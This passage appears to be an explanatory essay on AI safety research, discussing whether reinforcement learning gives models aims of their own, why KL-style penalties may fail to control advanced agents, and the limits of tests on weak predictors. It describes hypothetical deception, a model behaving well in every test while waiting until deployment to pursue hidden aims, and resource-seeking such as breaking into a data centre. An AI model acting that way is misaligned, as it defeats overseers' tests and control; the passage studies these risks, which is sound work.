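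Reinforcement learning gives more reason than predictive training to worry that a model will acquire aims of its own, because it selects the model for the results of its actions. Developers often try to limit this by penalising the model for moving too far from a purely predictive one. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) argues that this isn't a reliable way to control an advanced agent. A harmless predictor could therefore become a dangerous system after reinforcement learning, and finding aims in that system wouldn't show that prediction had produced them.

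### Much stronger predictors

The models that Tice and colleagues trained were too weak to test Yudkowsky's argument. A system can't seek more computers to improve its forecasts unless it can work out how to get them, and these models only chose between two written options. The researchers said that more realistic tests would need long reasoning and tool use, which their models couldn't manage. The absence of resource-seeking in such weak models is almost no evidence about how a predictor able to break into a data centre would behave.

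Stronger models would better test whether accuracy encourages planning, but good behaviour from them would still be ambiguous, because a predictor without aims and one waiting until deployment to pursue its aims could give the same answers in every test. Looking inside the network might distinguish them. Marks and colleagues cite evidence that post-trained models reuse many of the concepts they learned from prediction, which would help researchers recognise something like deception. But they warn that these concepts may be the easiest to find, so current methods could overlook an aim that doesn't resemble anything in human writing.

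For the same reason, we can't tell from the experiments on small models whether the Scientist AI bound would be low enough to give much protection with a far more capable predictor.
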